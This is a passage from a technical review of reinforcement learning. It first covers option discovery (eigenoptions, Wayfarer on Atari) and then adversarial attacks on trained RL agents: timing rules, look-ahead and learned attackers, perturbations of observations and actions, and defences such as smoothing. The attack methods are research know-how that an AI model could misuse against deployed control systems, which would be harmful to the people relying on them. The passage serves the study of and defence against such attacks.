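Many earlier agents with eigenoptions used them only for exploration, occasionally picking one at random. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) examines whether learning the options' values also speeds up credit assignment. The experiments used grids of four and nine rooms, with 100 runs per agent. When values were stored in tables and options were computed in advance, agents that learned the option values did better in nearly every layout than agents that used the options only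 for exploration.

That result reflects both exploration and credit assignment, because an agent that knows its options' values also chooses options differently. To separate the two, Kotamreddy and Machado restricted the agent to single actions and had it learn its options' values from those through intra-option learning. After every episode, they tested how quickly the agent reached the goal when it could use the options. Eigenoptions initially did better than options leading to doorways, but sometimes kept the agent on a slower route for longer. The test does not measure how much either kind of option adds to single actions.

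Discovering options during learning was less reliable. In the nine rooms, learning option values helped in most runs but did much worse in a few. Overrating a single action wastes only one step, but overrating an option can take the agent far from the goal. In one bad run, the agent came close to the goal early on but switched to another option before it could find the goal with single steps.

The gains also shrank when neural networks replaced the tables of values. Learning option values helped slightly in the nine-room layout but made no difference in the four-room one. When a network learned the options' policies too, there was no benefit in most layouts. Giving options a 10% chance of stopping at each step made learning slow and erratic, so the researchers ended every option after ten steps, even if the agent had spent some of those steps walking into a wall.

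### Wayfarer

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, applied the approach to much larger problems. Their agent, Wayfarer, trains three networks together from the same replay memory:

1. **The representation network** learns six eigenfunctions from the screen images. The agent ignores the first, which is constant.
2. **The skill network** learns a pair of options for each of the other five. One option earns reward for raising the eigenfunction's value and the other for lowering it, which gives ten options in total.
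3. **The main network** learns from the game score. It estimates the values of 18 single actions and the ten options, and picks whichever has the highest estimate, with some random noise for exploration.

When the main network picks an option, that option controls the agent and has a 20% chance of stopping at each step. It therefore lasts five steps on average, or a third of a second of play.

The slowest changes on a screen may have nothing to do with the agent. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, a network trained only to find slow changes tracked the two slowest cars. An option based on the resulting eigenfunction would reward the agent for the movement of traffic. Wayfarer's representation network is therefore also trained on inverse dynamics, in which it receives two screens from slightly different times and predicts the action the agent took at the earlier one. Unlike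 the cars, the player's position helps with this prediction. With the extra task, the slowest eigenfunction tracked the player's vertical position instead. The main network processes the screen separately, so it can still learn to avoid the cars.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or long-delayed rewards. They trained it five times per game for 200 million frames, with the same settings throughout. The table shows average scores over the last 10% of training. Rainbow and IQN are improved versions of DQN. DreamerV3 learns an explicit model of the game and collects experience from several copies of it at once. In the last column, 0 means random play and 1 means human performance.

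| Game | Human | Better of Rainbow and IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer | Wayfarer, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 1,188 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 | 1.36 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 1.16 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 1.14 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 1.01 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 1,829 | 4,187 | 0.88 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 | 0.49 |
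| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 18,829 | 35,640 | 5,077 | 0.28 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 5,829 | 1,935 | 0.06 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −0.1 | −3.1 | 0.03 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −29,961 | −29,709 | −0.99 |

Wayfarer's human-normalised scores had a mean of 0.54, a median of 0.69 and an interquartile mean of 0.65. The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. Overall, Wayfarer outperformed Rainbow and IQN and roughly matched DreamerV3. Its clearest gains were in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. Like the other agents, it never averaged above zero in Pitfall!, and it did worse than random play in Skiing. Rainbow and IQN had some advantages, including fewer actions to choose from and a signal when they lost a life.

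### Ablations and selected examples

To measure the effect of individual parts of Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado trained several versions with one part removed, called ablations, three times per game for 100 million frames. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of the version without options, its interquartile mean was 1.44 times as high, and its mean was 1.21 times as high.

The median gives the most favorable figure, but with ten games it depends only on the two in the middle of the ranking. In the main results, these are Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where Wayfarer did especially well and Rainbow and IQN scored almost nothing. The ablation supports the claim that options help on this set of games, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the game and the choice of average.

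Lintunen and Machado also claim that the options improve exploration, speed up credit assignment and generalise to new situations. They call their demonstrations of these benefits anecdotal, and the evidence differs for each one.

In demonstrations of exploration, a single option in Private Eye travelled through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. By 6% of the way through training, it could reach a gun that takes about 600 correct single actions to obtain. In Pitfall!, one option crossed a deadly puddle and another jumped over holes. But the researchers chose these examples and turned off the options' stopping rule to show them. In normal play, the agent would have to choose an option around 120 times over 600 steps. An ablation provides more systematic evidence, since a version that used options only for exploration remained competitive in the games that are hardest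 to explore.

The exploration-only version did worse than the full agent overall, which suggests that learning option values helps. However, it also explored by taking random actions, while the full agent added noise to its value estimates. When both versions explored with random actions, learning option values appeared to help only slightly. The main network uses the same three-step update for options and single actions, however long the option lasts, so any faster credit assignment must come mostly from the more direct routes that options take, and less from updates that span a whole option.

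The evidence for generalisation consists of two of the ten options in Montezuma's Revenge, taken when the agent had seen only the first room. In rooms it had never visited, one option still moved right and down ladders, the other moved left and used ropes, and both avoided skulls. No ablation measured how much this reuse contributed to the score.

A further ablation supports the inverse-dynamics training, since removing it lowered overall performance. The Freeway images illustrate a likely reason.

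### Subgoals made of a few features

Generalisation was the main aim of Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*. They argue that most methods of discovering options make the agent recreate an entire state. In Montezuma's Revenge, that could include the score, the number of lives and the position of every skull, a combination that may never occur again. Their method instead finds the few features that made a situation interesting:

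1. The agent uses an existing option to reach its subgoal, then explores from there, partly in search of novelty. The novelty of a state is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to similar states.
2. If a state is unusually novel, the program compares it with less novel states from around the same time.
3. It divides the screen into objects and estimates how much each one contributes to the novelty. In simple grid worlds, it replaces one object at a time with its earlier version and checks whether the novelty drops. In Montezuma's Revenge, it approximates Shapley values, which average an object's contribution over every order in which the objects could be added.
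4. It creates an option whose subgoal is to make only the important objects match. Everything else on the screen can differ.

One such subgoal required the player to have a sword near some skulls. Another required only that the player be in a certain part of the screen, in any room.

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds and Montezuma's Revenge, with five runs each. The method had the best final score in all three, ahead of an agent that sought novelty without options and an agent whose subgoals covered the whole image. Because an agent that reaches its subgoals more often also discovers more of them, the researchers also tested both option agents on the same fixed set of novel states. The agent with feature-based subgoals reached about 1,100 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while the one with whole-image subgoals scored 0.

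This test isolates the effect of how the agent defines a subgoal, which none of Wayfarer's ablations do. But the whole-image version required every pixel to match almost exactly, and a looser rule might have done better. The method also relied on a pretrained image model to find objects in Montezuma's Revenge. Unlike h-DQN, which used a custom detector, it chose the relevant objects itself.

The evidence for reuse is weaker. A typical subgoal matched about 71 different states, and the paper shows pictures of one that matched in several rooms. A match shows that the subgoal can be satisfied in a new room, but not that the option's policy can reliably reach it there.

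### Options that training leaves behind

Results from Wayfarer also suggest that an agent may use options less as it masters a task. For one run of Montezuma's Revenge, Lintunen and Machado grouped stored screens by room and calculated how often the main network would choose an option over a single action. Choosing at random would select an option 10 times out of 28, or 36%. The network chose options far more often than that in recently discovered rooms, then shifted towards single actions as the rooms became familiar.

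How Wayfarer stores experience helps explain this shift. When the agent starts an option, the replay memory records the option as its choice, but for each later step it records the single action taken. The main network can therefore learn the value of individual moves along a route that an option discovered. Lintunen and Machado describe this as distilling the options' behaviour into a policy over single actions. Recording single actions also protects the agent from changes in the options, because an option that once reached a key may behave differently after further training.

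The pattern comes from one run, and the calculation shows what the network would choose on stored screens, not how much time options spent in control. But the pattern fits a result from Nachum and colleagues, whose shadow agent learned to perform tasks with single actions from experience that a hierarchical agent had helped to collect.

Searching a finished agent for options can therefore miss their role in training. An agent may have needed options to discover a route to a key but later follow it one action at a time. An observer could easily mistake that route for an option. In Wayfarer, the skill network would still contain ten options, but their presence would not show that the agent still used them. Researchers could check by saving copies of the agent throughout training and disabling the options in each. If disabling them harms early copies but not the final one, the options helped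 the agent learn the behaviour but are no longer needed to produce it.

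## Attack experiments on the choice of moment

Training comparisons show the effect of long courses of action on an agent's learning. In attack experiments, researchers disturb a trained agent at chosen time steps to find when in an episode it is most vulnerable.

Most of these attacks apply adversarial perturbations to the agent's observations, a technique from research on image classifiers. A classifier processes each image separately, and any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. An agent's wrong action changes what it observes afterwards but may not reduce its reward. In Pong, a paddle that moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen has time to move back. Researchers therefore measure harm by lost reward rather than by wrong actions.

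The attacker also has to decide when to interfere. Because the attacker can attack or hold back at each step, an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible schedules. Even an attacker limited to exactly five attacks in 400 steps has about 83 billion schedules to choose from. The attacker also can't assess the steps one by one, because an attack at step 50 changes the situation at step 60.

### The uniform attack

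Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, avoided the timing problem by attacking at every step, which later papers call the uniform attack. They computed each perturbation with the fast gradient sign method, an existing attack on classifiers:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, θ the network's weights and y its output. J is a loss that grows as the network's preference for its current best action weakens. The gradient shows which direction of change in each pixel's value would raise that loss, and the attack changes every pixel's value by ε in that direction.

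The team attacked agents trained with DQN, A3C or TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, in four Atari games. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changes of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, though they are too small to be stored in an ordinary 8-bit image. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on one network also harmed others trained for the same game, though usually less.

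### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed the strategically-timed attack. Alongside it they introduced the "enchanting attack", which lures an agent towards a chosen state over many steps. The timing rule uses the preference gap, the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities:

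$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t,a) - \min_a \pi(s_t,a)$$

The attacker interferes whenever the gap reaches a threshold β, so a lower threshold means more attacks. At those steps, the attacker uses a perturbation meant to make the agent take the action to which it originally gave the lowest probability. The attack is timed this way because a strong preference suggests that the agent would lose reward by taking a different action, while nearly even probabilities suggest it has learned that its choice hardly matters.

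A DQN outputs values, so Lin and colleagues first convert them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s_t,k)/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best action. They set it to 1.

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) instead use entropy, divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1, and attack when it is low. The table compares the two measures for an agent with three actions.

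| Action probabilities | Preference gap | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the preference gap selects only the first case.

In five Atari games, Lin and colleagues found that attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage, on average, as attacking all of them. They did not try a random 25%, so we can't tell how much the choice of moment contributed. Qu and colleagues needed far fewer steps in Breakout. They reduced a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7 by changing a single pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of the game. A Breakout game has five lives, so they attacked little more than one frame per life.

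Researchers looked for decisive tokens in language models at the opposite end of the scale, where entropy is high. The two approaches are compatible because training has room to change a model's choice at high-entropy tokens, while random disturbance does the most harm elsewhere.

### Confidence and cost

The preference gap measures how strongly a policy prefers one action over another, which can differ greatly from how much a wrong action would reduce the return. In the 60-step corridor, a well-trained policy network might step right with a probability of 0.99 in every cell, giving a gap of 0.98. But one step left delays the agent by only two steps and reduces its expected return by 2%, so every step passes the attacker's test even though none is a critical moment.

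The gap can also be smaller in a dangerous state than in a safe one. If a car is heading straight for an obstacle, steering left and steering right may be equally good, while going straight would be disastrous. The last row of the table represents this case, and its gap is only about half that of the first row, which could describe a car on an empty road.

For Q-values, the result also depends on the scale of the rewards. Halfway along the corridor, the Q-value is 0.740 for moving right and 0.725 for moving left. Softmax with T = 1 turns these into probabilities that differ by only 0.007. If the reward for reaching the goal were 100 instead of 1, the gap would be 0.63, and at 1,000 it would be almost 1, although the best policy and the relative loss from a mistake would stay the same. A threshold that suits one game or training method may therefore be useless for another. Qu and colleagues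 had this problem with their entropy rule, which selected far fewer frames for DQN agents than for other agents at the same threshold.

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that published timing rules contradict each other. Some attackers act when the agent strongly prefers one action, while others act when its Q-values vary little, because an attack is then harder to notice.

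### Checking the gap against measured losses

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost of wrong actions directly. They define the true criticality of time t as the reward an agent is expected to lose if it acts at random for the next n steps and then returns to its policy:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random for } n \text{ steps}}[R_t]$$

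They estimate the real loss by replaying an episode up to time t, substituting random actions, and averaging the losses over many repetitions. This is too slow to use during play, so they treat quicker measures such as the preference gap as proxies and test how well these predict the real loss. Their version of the gap is the highest Q-value minus the lowest, without softmax, or the same difference between the logarithms of the action probabilities.

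In the Atari shooting game BeamRider, the gap was a noisy indicator of danger. Just before the agent lost its ship, the gap was among the highest 5% of its values in 47% of cases for an A3C agent and 22% for an agent trained with Ape-X, a distributed relative of DQN. A measure unrelated to danger would be that high in 5% of cases, so the gap is informative, but it missed most of the losses for both agents.

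Attack experiments usually overlook such misses because they disturb only the top-ranked steps, which shows whether those steps matter but not whether the others do. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier tests in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. Their own measure averages over random actions, so it can understate the damage an attacker could do. If one of three actions would lower the score by 10 points and the other two would have no effect, a single random action lowers it by 3.3 points on average, while an attacker who can choose the action lowers it by 10.

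### Looking a few steps ahead

The critical point attack of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the agent's confidence with a forecast of the consequences. The attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attack then proceeds as follows:

1. It predicts where the agent will be M steps later if nobody interferes.
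2. It repeats the prediction for every sequence of wrong actions lasting N steps, after which the agent follows its own policy again.
3. It scores each predicted state with a function T that measures danger, and compares the score with that of the undisturbed future.
4. It interferes only if the difference exceeds a threshold:

$$\lvert T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M}) \rvert > \Delta$$

In the driving simulator TORCS, T was the car's distance from the centre of the road, with N = 1 and M = 3. One wrong steering action was enough to cause a crash or loss of control, and the attack identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

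Sun and colleagues also plotted the preference gap for a version of the driving agent with seven steering actions. The gap was largest on a straight, where the agent was earning reward quickly but a wrong steering action did little harm. The look-ahead measure picked out the approach to a corner, where the car was unstable. In Pong and Breakout, the two measures rose and fell at similar times, so whether a strong preference marks a critical moment depends on the task.

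Choosing T requires knowledge of the game. In Breakout, Sun and colleagues based T on the distance between ball and paddle combined with the probability that the ball would fall, so they had to define danger in advance. Their second method, the antagonist attack, doesn't require such a definition. It uses another reinforcement learning agent, the antagonist, which decides at each step whether to interfere and which wrong action to cause, within a fixed number of attacks. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's.

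| Task | Steps attacked, preference gap | Steps attacked, critical point | Steps attacked, antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | About 80 | 1 | – |

Sun and colleagues give the six steps in Pong as 9% of the total and the five in Breakout as 4.5%, so the Atari counts seem to cover one point or one life rather than a whole game. They are therefore not comparable with Qu and colleagues' six frames. The antagonist also worked on simulated robots, where the preference gap does not apply because the actions are continuous. It needed one to five steps there, or at most 20 milliseconds of simulated time.

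Li and colleagues train a similar attacker but also reward it for stealth. Its reward is higher when a larger share of its attacks change the victim's action and when the victim's total reward falls, and lower when it attacks often.

Both kinds of learned attacker treat the victim's fixed policy as part of their environment. They can therefore account for long-term effects when choosing when to attack, without a formula for criticality, but they must first train against the victim.

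### Explanations that rank time steps

Researchers who want to explain agents face nearly the same problem as attackers choosing when to attack. Some of their methods rank the time steps of an episode by how much they affected its outcome, unlike saliency maps, which rank the pixels that influenced a single action.

In an early example, *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues collect episodes and train a separate model to predict each one's final reward. The model's last layer is a linear regression whose coefficients show how much each time step contributes to the prediction. To test the resulting ranking of steps, they take the longest unbroken run among the top-ranked steps, replay the episode up to that point, substitute random actions during the run and let the agent finish. The explanation is good if randomizing the actions in a short run changes the result a lot.

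Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build random actions into the explanation itself. They train a mask network that looks at each state and either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. Training minimises

$$\lvert \eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) \rvert$$

where η is the expected total reward, π̄ the original agent and π the agent with the mask. A mask that never interfered would achieve a perfect score, so training also pushes the network to interfere often. The steps it still leaves alone are the ones where the agent's own choice matters. This is almost the antagonist in reverse. Both are learned policies for interfering with a fixed agent, but the antagonist looks for the steps that do the most damage and the mask for those that do none.

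Other methods are variations on the same idea. causaLens' *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2021) ranks states by how important the decision made there is, and simplifies the policy by pruning low-ranked decisions. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts returns from video and masks parts of the input to find critical states.

### Do explainers and attackers pick the same moments?

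In Pong, StateMask gives its highest ranks to frames in which the ball approaches the agent's paddle, and the preference gap and the entropy rule largely select the same phase of play. But Pong is an easy case, because almost any sensible measure would select those frames.

Cheng and colleagues ran a broader comparison, forcing agents to act at random on the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. One ranking, from a method called LazyMDP, uses the highest Q-value minus the average Q-value, which is closely related to the preference gap. Another ranks states by their value. The figures are changes in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

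| Game | EDGE | State value | Q-value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

This is better evidence that timing matters than the original 25% result, because every method disturbs the same share of steps in the same way. In Pong, the attack can have almost no effect or make defeat nearly certain, depending on which steps are chosen. The choice matters much less in StarCraft II, perhaps because random actions on a tenth of the steps ruin most games regardless of when they occur.

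The table is less conclusive about which ranking is best. StateMask learns from the effects of random actions, which the test also uses, so it has an advantage over methods that only analyse recorded play. Several of the agents did not have Q-values, so Cheng and colleagues approximated them to calculate the gap. Results also vary with the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated robot has to run past a blocker, Guo and colleagues reported that random actions at EDGE's top 30 steps lowered the win rate by 35 points, but the drop for EDGE was under 3 points in Cheng and colleagues' test.

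More fundamentally, EDGE's rankings also differ from an attacker's because a step can predict the outcome without being a critical moment. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, as the agent misses the ball. Those steps predict the result very well. But if the paddle is already too far away to reach the ball, no action at that point can change the result, and the agent made its decisive mistake earlier.

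A critical moment also does not imply that the agent has longer units of behaviour, because the ball reaches the paddle at certain times regardless of what the agent represents internally. Connecting an attack with an option would require showing that, for the same screen, the damage depends on which option was running.

### Sparse attacks and protection

Newer attacks take several time steps into account. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a transformer to predict how much a multi-step attack would reduce a team's Q-values, then starts attacks more often where the predicted loss is greatest. The team also trains against these attacks to learn to cope with interference at the most damaging moments. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks guided by future reward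 connect each perturbation too weakly with the previous ones. Their attack strengthens that connection and matched or beat the main alternatives on Atari, simulated robots and a football game.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents with an explicit model of their environment, includes attacks on every n-th frame. This fixed schedule is a useful control for attacks that choose their moment. It also tests for a weakness that the preference gap cannot detect. These agents carry an internal state from step to step, so a false observation may do no harm when it arrives but still distort later decisions. The critical moment for attacking the observations of an agent with memory can therefore come well before the harmful action.

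Defenders can also use the rankings. Grushin and colleagues convert the preference gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before the chance of losing more than a set amount of reward reaches 5%. For the A3C agent and a tolerance of one unit of discounted reward, the margin averaged 9.2 actions over all episodes and 2.5 just before the ship was lost. They suggest that supervising the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins could prevent nearly half of the agent's losses. This figure is an upper limit, since the supervisor would also need to know a better action and have time to take it, and at 15 decisions a second, a warning one step ahead leaves 67 milliseconds to respond.

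Retraining at critical moments has brought modest gains. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games from the critical steps, recorded random actions that turned them into wins and reused those actions in similar states, which raised win rates by 1 to 3 points. Fine-tuning from StateMask's critical steps added between 0.5 and 2.4 points. *RICE* (2024) reports larger improvements than StateMask's method, using explanations of similar quality that take less computation. A narrower defence had the biggest effect: the You-Shall-Not-Pass runner's win rate rose by 35 points when Guo and colleagues hid a hostile opponent from it at the critical steps.

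Protecting only the top-ranked steps would still leave the agent vulnerable, because an attacker who knows the ranking can target other steps. Disturbing several steps can also cause harm even when disturbing any one of them looks harmless. In Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues found that the paddle could recover from one wrong move but not from two in a row, so a test that disturbed one step at a time would have missed this weakness.

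## Attack experiments with interference planned over many steps

To plan interference over several steps, an attacker needs a way to predict how the agent and its surroundings will respond. Researchers have given attackers a learned model of the game, a copy of the simulator, or the chance to practise against the agent. These attacks target agents that have finished training and do not depend on a hidden trigger planted beforehand.

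### Luring an agent to a chosen state

The enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues tries to bring an agent from its current state to a target state H steps later. It relies on a video prediction model, a network that takes the current screen and a sequence of actions and outputs the screen to expect afterwards. The researchers trained this model on recordings of the game, with no information about the agent's network. At each step, the attack proceeds as follows:

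1. It draws 2,000 random action sequences of length H and predicts the final screen for each.
2. It keeps the 400 sequences whose final screens are closest to the target, then draws new sequences that favour the actions common in those 400. After five rounds, the best sequence becomes the plan.
3. It perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the first action of the plan. The search for a perturbation aims to change no pixel by more than 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1.
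4. It lets the game respond, then plans again from the new state.

The plan assumes that the attacker can make the agent take any action, so at each step the perturbation has to make it take the planned one. The attacker replans at every step so that one failure doesn't ruin the rest of the attack.

To avoid choosing targets by hand, Lin and colleagues saved each game at ten points, played H random actions, and used the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack. In Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q*bert, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away (under three seconds of play). It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appearing at random made the video model less accurate.

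These targets may have been easy to reach. An agent that steps left or right at random for 40 steps from the middle of a corridor ends up, on average, only about five cells from where it started. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the final screen was close enough to the target in pixel values, a measure that can miss a small but decisive object such as a ball. They did not report how often an undisturbed agent would have met the same standard.

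The attacker plans the long sequence of actions in this attack. The agent chooses each action separately, based on a falsified screen, so the attack's success is not evidence that the agent has options or plans of its own.

### Spending a shared budget unevenly

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, altered an agent's actions instead of its observations. In a robot, this would mean changing the commands on their way to the motors. The researchers compared two attackers. The myopic attacker chooses a change δ_t to the current action a_t by solving

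$$\min_{\delta_t}\; R(s_t,\,a_t+\delta_t) + \sum_{j>t} R(s_j,a_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta_t \rVert \le b$$

where R is the agent's reward and b is the largest change allowed at any one step. This attacker does count later rewards, but every step has its own limit, so it can't save strength for a better moment. The look-ahead attacker chooses the changes for a window W of H steps together. In the simplest version, it solves

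$$\min_{\{\delta_j\}}\; \sum_{j \in W} R(s_j,\,a_j+\delta_j) + \sum_{j \text{ after } W} R(s_j,a_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in W} \lVert \delta_j \rVert \le B$$

Here B is a shared attack budget, which limits the total size of the changes over the window. In both problems, the agent's policy determines each later action and the dynamics determine each later state, so one altered action can affect all of them.

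With a budget of 5 over 5 steps, the myopic attacker gets 1 per step. The look-ahead attacker can also use 1 per step, or it can divide the budget unevenly, such as 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 or 0, 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0. Suppose the agent can fully correct any disturbance smaller than 2. Five disturbances of size 1 would then have no lasting effect, while two of size 2.5 could tip the agent over.

To find a good schedule, the look-ahead attacker runs a copy of the agent through a copy of the environment for H steps. It calculates a harmful change at each step, using the agent's Q-values or action probabilities as a stand-in for future reward, and shrinks the changes to fit the budget. It then applies only the first change, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again for the rest of the window. In the published algorithm, the simulated agent takes its normal actions, so the look-ahead finds the most promising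 moments to attack along the agent's undisturbed route. The attacker accounts for the effects of its changes only when it replans.

The main experiments used a PPO agent in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with budgets of 3, 4 and 5 and windows of 5 and 10 steps. With a budget of 3 over 5 steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the agent's reward. With a budget of 5 over 5 steps, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did severe damage. Spreading the same budget over 10 steps generally weakened the attacks. The look-ahead attacker's advantage also shrank at higher budgets, because both attackers approached the most damage they could do. The look-ahead attacker was also generally stronger on four simulated walking robots.

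How the attack spent its budget indicated which controls were vulnerable. With a budget of 4 over 5 steps, it spent more on the up-down engine than on the left-right engines in all but one episode. In one episode, the lander touched down, rose again and hovered until time ran out. By then the attack had stopped disturbing the left-right engines but kept disturbing the up-down engine, which made the lander waste fuel. Lee and colleagues suggest using such patterns to decide what to protect. They did not test whether protecting the up-down engine would make the agent safer, and an attacker might switch to the other engines.

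The attacker must be able to change the agent's commands, read its network's weights and run a copy of its training environment. The copy starts from the same random seed, and the attacker keeps it in step by replaying every earlier action, so the attacker can foresee random events that a real attacker could not. The results are best read as a measure of how much timing can add when prediction is nearly perfect.

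### The attacker as a learning agent

An attacker can also learn long-term effects by practising. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the theory with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP, a set B(s) of false states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. The agent chooses its action from the false state, but the environment responds from the true one. For a fixed policy π, the agent's value under the strongest possible attacker satisfies

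$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

This resembles an agent's Bellman equation, except that the attacker minimises over observations instead of maximising over actions. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. As in the antagonist attack, the victim is part of the environment, but here the attacker acts by choosing what the victim sees.

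The 60-step corridor shows how such an attacker can gain by planning ahead. If the goal is at cell 30, a well-trained agent steps right from lower cells and left from higher ones. Suppose the attacker can misreport the agent's position by up to two cells. It reports the true position until the agent reaches cell 29, then reports cell 31. The agent steps left to cell 28, sees its true position, steps right to 29 and sees 31 again, so it never reaches the goal. A single false report would have reduced the agent's return by only about 2%, so an attack at that step would have seemed harmless in a test of single steps.

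Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage, proportional to the largest change in the policy's action probabilities between any state and the false states the attacker may show in its place. With the goal at cell 60, the agent steps right everywhere, so misreporting its position has no effect. In general, however, the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no attack could lower the return by more than 200 even without the proof, and the proven limit is below 200 only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. In practice, the limit motivated a defence called smoothing, which penalises a policy during training when small changes in its input alter its actions.

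Smoothing cannot fix every weakness. In the corridor, for example, the best actions differ on either side of cell 30. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state environment in which the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward under attack, while an agent acting at random is unaffected. In some environments, no policy without memory is best in every state when each policy faces its own strongest attacker.

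A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) put the theory into practice in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They used PPO to train attackers against simulated walking robots, without needing access to the victim's weights. They also tested a defence that trains the agent and the attacker in turn, so each learns to counter the other's latest version. The defended agents in the table combine this alternating training with smoothing and a recurrent network. The last column gives their lowest average reward under six types of attack.

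| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, random noise | PPO, strongest earlier attack | PPO, learned attack | Defended, no attack | Defended, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

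Earlier attacks made Ant and HalfCheetah nearly stop, while the learned attacks made them move backwards. Random noise of the same maximum size did far less harm, so most of the harm came from the direction of the learned perturbations.

Memory gives a defender information that a single observation lacks. In the corridor, an agent that remembers stepping right from cell 28 could ignore the false report that it is now at 31. But memory alone was not enough in HalfCheetah, where an undefended recurrent agent scored −886 under attack, slightly worse than the agent without memory. In Ant, alternating training with a recurrent network scored 716 under attack and smoothing alone scored 2,511, so the score of 3,765 required combining them.

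### Correlated perturbations and delayed sensors

The attackers in these experiments choose a perturbation from the current state alone. The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer, the attack by He and colleagues, also considers the states, actions and perturbations that came before. It looks back over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, so it can combine a short-term aim, such as changing the next action, with a longer one. It learns from recordings of earlier attacks, and an advantage estimate tells it which perturbations did more damage than expected. Because such estimates can be far too high in unfamiliar situations, the method replaces each advantage A with

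$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda \lvert A \rvert}$$

With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes about 0.09, while an estimate of 100 becomes 0.99. This preserves small differences and prevents one large overestimate from dominating.

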